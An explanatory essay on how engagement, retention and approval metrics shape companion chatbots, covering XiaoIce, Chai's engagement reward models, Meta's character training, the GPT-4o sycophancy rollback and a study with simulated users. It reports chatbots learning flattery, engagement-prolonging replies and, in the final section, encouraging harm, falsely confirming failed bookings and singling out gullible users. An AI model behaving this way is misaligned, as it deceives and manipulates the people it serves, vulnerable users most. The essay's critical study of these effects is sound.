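# How engagement, retention and emotional resonance targets can reward harmful companion-app design

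## Companion apps and the numbers used to run them

A companion app is a chatbot offered mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The user types or speaks to a character that has a name, a personality and usually a face, and can get replies at any hour. A large language model generates the replies. It is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever it receives.

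Companies that run companion apps can measure how long a user talks, whether she returns the next day, whether she pays and whether she taps a thumbs-up, but they cannot directly observe whether talking to the app left her better off. They use these numbers to guide much of their work on the apps, and the worry is that this favours designs that keep people using the apps without doing them any good. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report that followed a workshop Stanford University organised with the AI company Anthropic, asks the industry to resist "engagement-maximizing incentives". It also lists benefits, including reduced loneliness, and leaves the net effect on users an open question.

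### Which products count

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion to name and customise. The rebuilt 2026 version has lifelike 3D avatars, real-time video calls and a new memory system. On Character.AI, users create characters that other people can chat with. Chai, Talkie (from the Chinese developer MiniMax) and PolyBuzz also offer large catalogues of characters.

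Character.AI went through bankruptcy and named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its consumer platform, at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The platform will keep running under the new owner.

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini belong here too when people use them for company. Linthicum and colleagues call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", because the same bonds and risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that among American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Some of those people will have used ChatGPT only for work and another chatbot for company, but a count limited to dedicated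 apps would still miss a lot of companionship.

### How many people use them

The best current figure for young people comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in Gault (2026), *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may alter people's social lives, or something else may explain both. Most respondents were not isolated, as about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that a separate survey in 11 countries, by the youth organisation Young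 Life, also found that more than a third had an AI companion.

Among adults, estimates of companion use depend heavily on how it is defined. Elon University puts it at 27% of American adult internet users, but counts anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Within that group, 66% had used one to entertain themselves, 20% when feeling lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That is roughly 5% of adult internet users using a chatbot when lonely and 2% for romance. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the poll, surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said it at times wanted to keep them talking.

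Romantic use is more common among young people. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports on a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married regularly used romantic chatbots.

Companies' own counts need more care, because "users" can mean different things. Replika advertises more than 42 million users worldwide, which looks like the number of people who have ever signed up. Kahn (2023), in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, gave the company's figures as 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers. In a January complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cites over 20 million monthly active users and over 180 million monthly website visitors. The larger figure probably counts visits, including many by the same person.

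Paying users are a much smaller group still. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported revenue running at about $30 million a year, most of it from a $9.99 monthly subscription. Even if all of it came from subscriptions, that would mean about 250,000 subscribers, a little over 1% of monthly users. Replika's 2023 figures imply that one in four of its users paid.

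Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. An MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion-app users found much lighter use. Only 15% logged on every day, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*.

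An app can have short sessions and high average daily use. Several short sessions add up, a few very heavy users can raise the average, and a daily average may leave out people who didn't use the app that day. Chat logs show how intense use can get. *New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a study for which 244 Character.AI users donated 4,363 sessions containing 413,509 messages, or about 95 messages a session. People who volunteer their logs may well chat more than most.

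### The measures

Session length is the time from the start of a visit to its end. Software cannot always detect when someone has left, so companies commonly end a session after a fixed period of inactivity, often 30 minutes. A user who chats from 9:00 to 9:20 and again from 11:00 to 11:10 has two sessions averaging 15 minutes. If she sends 12 messages in the first and 4 in the second, she averages 8 messages per session. Mean conversation length is the number of messages per session averaged over all users.

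Day-N retention is the share of new users who use the product on the Nth day after their first use. Suppose 1,000 people install an app on 1 June. If 400 of them open it on 2 June, 200 on 8 June and 100 on 1 July, then day-1 retention is 40%, day-7 retention 20% and day-30 retention 10%.

The ratio of daily to monthly users is the number of people active on an average day divided by the number active at any point in the month. An app with 300,000 daily and 1 million monthly users scores 30%. The same score can describe very different patterns of use. Every user might open the app nine days in thirty, or about 28% might open it every day while the rest open it only once.

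Churn is the loss of users who leave for good. Free users rarely announce that they are leaving, so a company has to pick a cut-off, such as 30 days without a visit. Churn is easier to measure among subscribers. If an app has 1,000 subscribers at the start of a month and 100 of them cancel during it, monthly churn is 10%.

Lifetime value is the money a company expects from a customer before she leaves. In the simplest version, it equals the monthly payment divided by monthly churn. At $9.99 a month and 10% churn, the average subscriber stays ten months and brings in $99.90, before the cost of running the model. If churn falls to 8%, lifetime value rises by a quarter, to about $125, which partly explains why companies watch retention so closely. The emphasis differs a little between subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases.

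Star ratings and thumbs-up votes record users' approval. A star rating scores the whole app from one to five, and the company can choose when to ask for it. A thumbs-up applies to one reply. If users vote on 300 of 10,000 replies and 240 of the votes are positive, the approval rate is 80%, based on 3% of replies.

### One user's month

Lena, an invented user, has just moved to a new city and installs a companion app on 1 June. She comes back the next day, and during the first week she uses the chatbot to practise inviting a colleague to dinner. On day 7 she is at that dinner and does not open the app. On day 10 she pays $9.99 for a month of voice calls. On day 14 she describes a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot takes Lena's side, and she taps the thumbs-up. She does not call her sister again that month. On day 18 the app asks for a rating just after a warm exchange, and she gives it five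 stars. From day 20 she stays up talking to the chatbot past two in the morning and arrives late for work. After day 26 she stops using the app, except for two minutes on day 30, when she opens it to find the cancel button.

| Measure | What the company records | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 40 sessions averaging 45 minutes | Some helped her make a friend, others cost her sleep |
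| Messages per session | 50 | Whether she was enjoying herself or going round in circles |
| Day-1 retention | Returned | Her reason for returning |
| Day-7 retention | Did not return | She was at the dinner she had rehearsed |
| Day-30 retention | Returned | She came to cancel |
| Daily over monthly users | Active on 26 of the first 30 days | The late mornings at work |
| Churn | One subscriber lost, in July | Why she left |
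| Lifetime value | $9.99, against a forecast of $99.90 | Any cost to her beyond the price |
| Star rating | Five stars | The bad nights, which came later |
| Thumbs-up | One reply approved | The sister's side of the quarrel |

Day 7 counted as a failure in the retention figure, although the app had done about the best thing a companion app can do. Day 30 counted as a success. Long use is not in itself a sign of harm, since a housebound man could produce almost the same log in a month when the evening chat was the best part of his day.

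Return visits are a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what matters, which here is whether Lena benefits. A proxy works fairly well as long as it rises and falls with the benefit. It becomes misleading once someone finds a change that raises visits but leaves the benefit unchanged or lowers it.

### How a measure gets into the product

Developers can use a measure such as engagement when they train the language model, choose between finished versions, or design features around the chat. People often call all three "optimising for engagement", which makes it hard to tell what a company did.

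Developers train a language model in stages. They first have it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more probable. A model at this stage can continue any text but is erratic in conversation, so developers train it further on example conversations of the kind they want.

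Developers then usually use a reward model, which is trained to predict a score for a reply. In a common version, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. If reply A scores d points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% for no gap, about 73% for a gap of one point and 88% for two. The reward model can then score replies that no person has judged. Developers may have the chatbot draft several replies and send only the top-scoring one, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. Or they may use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

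What the chatbot learns then depends on where the scores came from. If raters picked the more helpful reply, it learns to write replies that raters find helpful. If the score was whether the user sent another message, it learns to write replies that get another message, and it can start flattering users without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan, in a 2025 workshop paper that Iyer summarises, blame this kind of training for companions that consistently affirm what users do, feel and think.

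A company can use engagement data to choose between chatbot versions without training on it. In an A/B test, the company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. Suppose 50,000 new users get the current chatbot and 50,000 get a candidate, and day-7 retention is 20.0% for the current version and 20.8% for the candidate. Because users are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, and if both versions retained users equally well, a gap at least that large would appear in fewer than one in 500 tests. The company will probably release the candidate unless it worsens a guardrail metric, a measure such as crashes or complaints that must not get worse. The company can do this without knowing why the candidate retained more people, which might be because it is funnier or because it is needier.

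Repeatedly choosing between versions of an app can have much of the same effect as training. According to a Similarweb digest of company news, Replika tested more than 100 versions before it released a larger language model in May 2023. A company that uses a metric to pick one version from a hundred will tend to get the version that best exploits that metric, partly through luck.

Features are the most familiar route, since social media and games use them too. A product team that sees new users leaving after the first day might add a reward for daily chats, a notification, or a relationship status that only subscribers can unlock. The law researcher Claire Boine told Scientific American that within two minutes of signing up to Replika she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" A timer and a stock phrase could produce such a message without a language model, so retraining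 the chatbot might not remove it, and an audit of only the model's conversational replies could miss it.

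## Training chatbots for longer conversations and return visits

Microsoft released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, and its designers wanted people to talk to it for a long time. Engineers build assistants such as Siri to finish a task and end the exchange quickly, but Shum, He and Li (2018) write in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* that a social chatbot should take its time. In one of their examples, a user asks what time it is. The chatbot first replies with something else, gives the time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. This is a poor way to tell someone the time, but it makes sense if the aim is more turns of conversation, which was the measure Microsoft chose.

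### XiaoIce and turns per session

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the chatbot's developers tried to maximise the expected number of turns per session, where a turn is one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply. They estimated this number by averaging over millions of users for one to six months, because a short test could mislead them. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen today's conversation, but few people will come back to it. Averaging over months guards against tricks that annoy people, but not against habits that people enjoy and that do them no good.

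XiaoIce's designers treated a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice. At each turn, the system starts in a state, which includes the conversation so far and what the software has inferred about the user's mood and interests. It then takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the designers sought the one with the highest expected total reward. If the reward is one point per turn, a session's total is the number of turns. XiaoIce's policy had two levels. The upper one picked a skill, such as casual chat, music talk or ticket booking, and the lower one picked the reply within that skill.

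When conversations are already long, losing slightly fewer users after each reply adds a lot of turns. If the user stays after each turn with the same probability p, the expected session is 1/(1 − p) turns. That is 5 turns at p = 80%, about 23 at 95.7% and about 29 at 96.5%.

In practice, the system was less mathematical. Microsoft's engineers wrote many of the rules by hand and used A/B tests to judge changes. The ranker, which scored candidate replies, was the component closest to a modern reward model. People labelled 50,000 dialogues for it. They gave a reply a 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, a 1 if it would probably keep it going, and a 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive it forward. In one example, a user complains of a stomach ache. Telling the user that exercise is healthy gets a 0, asking whether the user has drunk hot water gets a 1, and inviting the user to come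 and chat as a distraction gets a 2.

Another component detected boredom. When a user's messages turned bland ("OK", "I see"), the software could bring up a new topic. In a one-month test, this added half a turn to the average chat.

Before each reply, the empathy module rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then profiled the user's current state, including the topic, the intent, the emotion, the user's opinion and, where Microsoft knew them, details such as age and interests. Finally, it drew up a matching profile for the reply, so that the answer would suit both the user's mood and XiaoIce's character, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. Microsoft tested the module on the social network Weibo and saw no significant change in turns per session, while the number of active users rose from 0.5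 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues give no growth figure for a comparison group, so the module may account for only part of the increase. Still, the result is an early hint that conversation length and the number of users can respond to different things.

By July 2018 XiaoIce had 660 million users, counting everyone who had subscribed. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, up from 5 in the first version, while conversations between people averaged 9 in Microsoft's own user study. The longest text session, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Zhou and colleagues, who checked that the user was not another bot, present this session as evidence that XiaoIce was achieving its goal of long-term relationships. In the same passage they mention a 30-minute timeout that makes people take small breaks, "for the sake of the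 user's health". So the designers had noticed that such sessions might be bad for people, but still counted them as a success.

### How Chai rewarded replies that kept people talking

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, got labels from its users without asking them for anything, whereas Microsoft needed people to label XiaoIce's dialogues by hand. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's method in unusual detail.

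Their main measure was mean conversation length. If C₁, C₂, … Cₘ are m sessions, and |C| is the number of user messages in a session, then

MCL = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₘ|) / m

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Chai trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland.

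The company then collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with one of the chatbot's replies. A conversation with six replies therefore produced six partial conversations. For each one, the company recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether she pressed the button to regenerate a reply, and any star rating she gave.

Next came the labels. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. For a conversation of L turns, the label yᵢ of the i-th reply is

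yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ L − K

yᵢ = 0 if i > L − K

(The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, and this version follows the paper's text.)

Chai used these rows to train a reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2. Given the user's messages u and the chatbot's replies r up to that point, it estimates the probability that the latest reply is an engaging one:

R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | u₁ … uᵢ, r₁ … rᵢ)

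In the live app the chatbot drafts N replies to each message, and the app sends the top-scoring one, r*:

r* = argmax R(r), over the N drafts

In an invented example with K = 2, a user named Omar has fallen out with his brother. He sends the chatbot six messages and gets six replies. He spends the first four exchanges explaining the quarrel, and in its fifth reply the chatbot suggests that he ring his brother. Omar writes back that he will, the chatbot wishes him luck, and he closes the app and makes the call. Replies 1 to 4 each get a 1 because Omar sent at least two more messages after them. Reply 5 gets a 0 because he sent only one more, and reply 6 gets a 0 because he sent none. Reply 5, which gave the best advice in the conversation, therefore enters the training data as a negative example.

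One conversation like this would hardly matter. People also leave for unrelated reasons, such as a bus arriving, and this noise mostly averages out over millions of rows of data. But any kind of reply that regularly comes just before people leave will get low scores, and that includes replies that settle what the user came to talk about.

A week later Omar comes back and writes that his brother has not answered. The chatbot drafts four replies. The scores below are invented too.

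| Draft | Predicted chance of two more messages |
|---|---|
| Give him a few days and then try again. | 52% |
| You could ask your mother to have a word with him. | 57% |
| I'm sorry. That must hurt. | 61% |
| He never deserved you. What did he say last time? | 78% |

The app sends the last draft. Its calculation measures only the chance that Omar will type two more messages, not whether the reply serves his interests. With other drafts, the app might have chosen a joke or a thoughtful question, and plenty of what keeps people talking is harmless.

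Chai tuned the settings with live tests. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values did not help. Drafting 16 replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations by 13.6%, but the company stayed with four because extra drafts took more computing time, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. Ten times as many training rows added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters in the reward model added 5. A popular app collects such rows as people use it, so the method improves as the user base grows.

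Of the 531,044 conversations that Chai counted on its app for 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1%, or about 530, had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations could distort the average length, Chai left out those with more than 100 messages. This was statistically reasonable, but it meant that the company's main measure of engagement excluded the heaviest use, which is the most relevant to concerns about overuse. The reward model may still have learned from those conversations. Unless Chai filtered its training rows in the same way, a 500-turn conversation would supply 500 rows, 498 of them labelled as engaging.

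### Length and retention as separate targets

The most interesting result comes from a 30-day test on new users. One group got the chatbot with no reward model. The other three got it with reward models that predicted that the user would continue the conversation, that the user would not regenerate the reply, or both. The table gives changes relative to the first group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of regenerated replies | Day-30 retention |
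|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of the comparison group were still using the app on day 30, a 30.3% gain would mean that about 13% of the other group were.

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users left alone barely lengthened conversations but produced twice the retention gain. A company therefore cannot assume that whatever lengthens conversations will also bring users back. The paper's abstract somewhat blurs this by saying that a rise in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. In the 30-day test, the 30.3% retention gain came with conversations that were only 16.8% longer.

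The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points either way. If those are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, which is decent evidence of a real difference. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% is smaller than its standard error, so rewarding both may be no better for retention than rewarding only the absence of retries.

Why the retry label did so well is unclear. All three reward models reduced regenerated replies by about the same amount, so how often users rejected replies cannot explain the differences in retention. Perhaps the continuation reward favours replies that leave something unresolved, which prompt an immediate answer but become tiresome within a month. The published figures cannot confirm this guess.

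Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app but report no measure of wellbeing, such as whether users felt better, slept less or saw less of their friends. The test therefore gives no evidence that the reward models harmed or helped anyone. As with Lena's log, longer use alone is not evidence of harm, and Chai could increase both conversation length and return visits without finding out whether people were better off.

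Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, ran from 2016 to 2019. It was an English-language sibling of XiaoIce with the persona of a 21-year-old woman. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 Zo users. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin point out that this is only a correlation. Long sessions might tire people out, or some people might binge on a novelty and then leave. Zo also remembered almost nothing between sessions, so a user who had confided in it could return the next day and find that it had no record of the conversation.

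The pattern looks different when users are grouped by what they wanted. People who sought friendship from Zo talked longer and came back more often than those who mainly wanted conversation. They averaged 22.8 exchanges per session and 12.2 sessions, compared with 17.7 exchanges and 4 sessions. They made up about 5% of the users who took any real interest in Zo but, based on average totals, produced about 14% of the exchanges. Many of them seemed to be young people who complained of having no friends or of being bullied. If a company trains on every logged reply, people like these will supply a much larger share of its training data than their share of users.

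### Chai's later work

Chai's next major paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested a blend of three small models, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. The app picked one of them at random for each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so their style influenced its own. Chai gave separate groups of new users the blend, one of its three models alone, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, and compared retention and time spent over 30 days.

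Each small model on its own was less engaging than GPT-3.5, while the blend beat GPT-3.5 on both measures with about a twentieth of the computation. Some of this advantage may come from selecting for engagement, because the small models used Chai's reward model to select their replies and GPT-3.5 apparently did not. But the small models also used the reward model when tested individually and were still less engaging than GPT-3.5, so blending them seems to have helped.

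Lu and colleagues call retention the industry standard and treat time spent as their main objective. They infer from the results that users found the blend more "engaging, entertaining and useful". "Engaging" and "entertaining" are plausible readings of the data, but "useful" does not follow, since people can spend a great deal of time on things they do not find useful. The paper also shows that Vicuna, the largest of the three models in the blend, kept fewer users at the start but then lost them more slowly, so the same two chatbots could rank differently on early and late retention.

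Chai has kept these targets. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page ties improvements in its AI to "metrics such as monetization and engagement". In a June 2025 press release carried by WFMJ, the company said it also used newer training methods that alter the chatbot itself, and credited them with more engaging conversations and better day-30 retention. One of these methods, direct preference optimisation, makes the chatbot more likely to give the preferred reply of a pair, without needing a separate reward model. The release also said that Chai users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT users and had 30% more sessions, which would make each session about 2.3 times as long on average.

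There is one reported glimpse of what such training can do to a chatbot's manners. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored interview with Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, and two of its engineers mentions a model trained for engagement that began to end every message with a question. This is second-hand, but it is what one would expect from a reward for getting an answer. (What Chai's characters do when a user tries to say goodbye is a separate matter, covered later.)

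### Meta's social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent account, describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model behind the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of days in the test period on which a user engaged, averaged across all users. Depth is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all. For example, if four users are active on 7, 3, 0 and 0 days of a week, breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36%. If the two active users send 200 and 20 messages, depth is 110 messages per active user.

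Meta relied less on raw user behaviour than Chai had. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the main score. The developers found signals from real users too noisy for the main score, but used two of them to help choose good replies as training examples: the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. They then trained the chatbot to imitate the chosen replies and used reinforcement learning to raise its scores. This training changed the chatbot itself, whereas Chai's 2023 system had only filtered an existing chatbot's drafts.

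Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the baseline on both measures in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. As at Chai, a larger gain in one measure did not always come with a larger gain in the other. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.5%, while version 14 raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%.

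Version 12 was the failure, because training had produced replies that scored well but that people did not want. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but another, trained on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use rose sharply. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. This guards against faulty estimates of engagement, but it would not catch a version that people found absorbing and that made their lives worse.

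Meta also checked each version before release for other problems, including safety violations and needless refusals. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most users probably welcomed that, but a reply telling someone at two in the morning to go to bed could easily count as preachy, and none of the response metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures how users are doing.

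Retention is hard to train on directly, because whether someone comes back next week depends on much besides any single reply. In an earlier experiment with Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose a quicker signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply, which is similar to the thumbs-up votes OpenAI has used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An extra ten percentage points went with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This does not show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because people who give hearts on day one may simply be keener to begin with.

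Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions from users and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Hearts are rare, so even the larger gain is a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the people most affected were those using a general assistant like a companion app.

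The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so farewells scored well, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In one logged conversation, the user repeatedly types gibberish, and the chatbot keeps saying bye and telling the user to take care. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is the opposite of the habit reported at Chai, where training rewarded a different user action. Han and colleagues left training for retention itself to future work.

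## Using approval and perceived helpfulness as the reward

A thumbs-up seems a better target than another message because the user has at least judged the reply. When Omar took some good advice and closed the app, Chai's labels counted the reply as a failure. If the company had rewarded approval instead, he might have tapped the thumbs-up before ringing his brother, and the advice would have entered the training data as a success.

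Training on immediate votes captures how a reply feels when the user reads it but misses its later effects. Lena, the invented user who had quarrelled with her sister, approved a reply that took her side because it comforted her at the time. Any damage to the relationship built up over the following weeks, and few people scroll back through a month of chat to change a vote. A reply suggesting that her sister had a point would have stung at once but might have led to a phone call later, which an immediate vote could not reflect.

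A slight preference among raters can also become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose people compare pairs of replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user, and pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeing reply 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning typically maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and the solution to that problem is

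new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree 30% of the time would now agree about 76% of the time, although the raters were not far from indifferent.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how biased comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can lead to a biased reward model, and then to a more biased chatbot. It proposes a constraint that stops training from raising the rate of agreement, while keeping the chatbot otherwise as close as possible to what unconstrained training would produce. According to the paper, the evidence from real models is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

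### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published two of the main accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short statement from the days after the episode, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added technical detail on 2 May. A third account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

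OpenAI trains its chatbots on reward signals that include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, such as better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small share of users, looking at their votes, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they used the product. The results were good. According to the newspaper, engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful, and one they called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

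HH also had to pass what the company calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

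In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but never recorded it as a formal objection, though they give different impressions of how clearly the company had been warned. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

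OpenAI went ahead because users in the test had liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

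OpenAI restored a late-March version known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. The newspaper reports that GG was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid the most conspicuous change but left a milder form of the same problem.

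OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that the new signals had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user votes had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. It added that memory may have made the problem worse in some cases. Employees gave the newspaper a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI called its own an early assessment, and it didn't report a test in either statement in which engineers removed only the voting signal. The votes probably contributed to the problem, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

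Oddly, people in the A/B test liked a chatbot that the public was mocking within two days. Perhaps one flattering reply seems kind, and the praise becomes absurd only when people see it given to every idea, including other people's. An average can also hide a minority who hate a change, and ChatGPT's most vocal users were the ones who complained.

HH did well on both votes and return visits, so checking one against the other would not have revealed the problem to OpenAI. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future, and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B results look good. Tracking long-term satisfaction would catch flattery that people tire of, but if they keep enjoying it, only the second change could catch it.

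### Training on simulated users

It would be unethical to train a chatbot on the approval of vulnerable people to see what happens to them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated people in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies.

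The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, a method that makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, without needing pairs of replies to compare. They then ran new conversations with the updated chatbot, collected new ratings and trained it again, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long and began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings.

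| Setting | What earned good ratings | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with a user who wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | Encouragement, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Anything except news of the failure | False confirmations, or attempts to talk the user out of the trip |
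| Advice for a user unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Replies that came after the user had tried it and enjoyed it | Advice that left out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the opinion the question implied | Strong agreement with even extreme opinions |

The original chatbot behaved well except for some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the original chatbot.

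Every simulated user in that first experiment rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking task, where customers couldn't see the failure, but much less plausible for the therapy-style conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two kinds. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, while a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave them to encouragement. Each conversation began with background on the user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

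Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in their conversations while giving everyone else appropriate advice. So few were enough because the chatbot could use the background to tell the two groups apart and get the best rating from both. If it had to treat everyone alike, and encouragement earned +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, encouragement would average −0.96 and training would eliminate it. The effect persisted when the background no longer described the gameable users as gullible, as long as something in it distinguished them.

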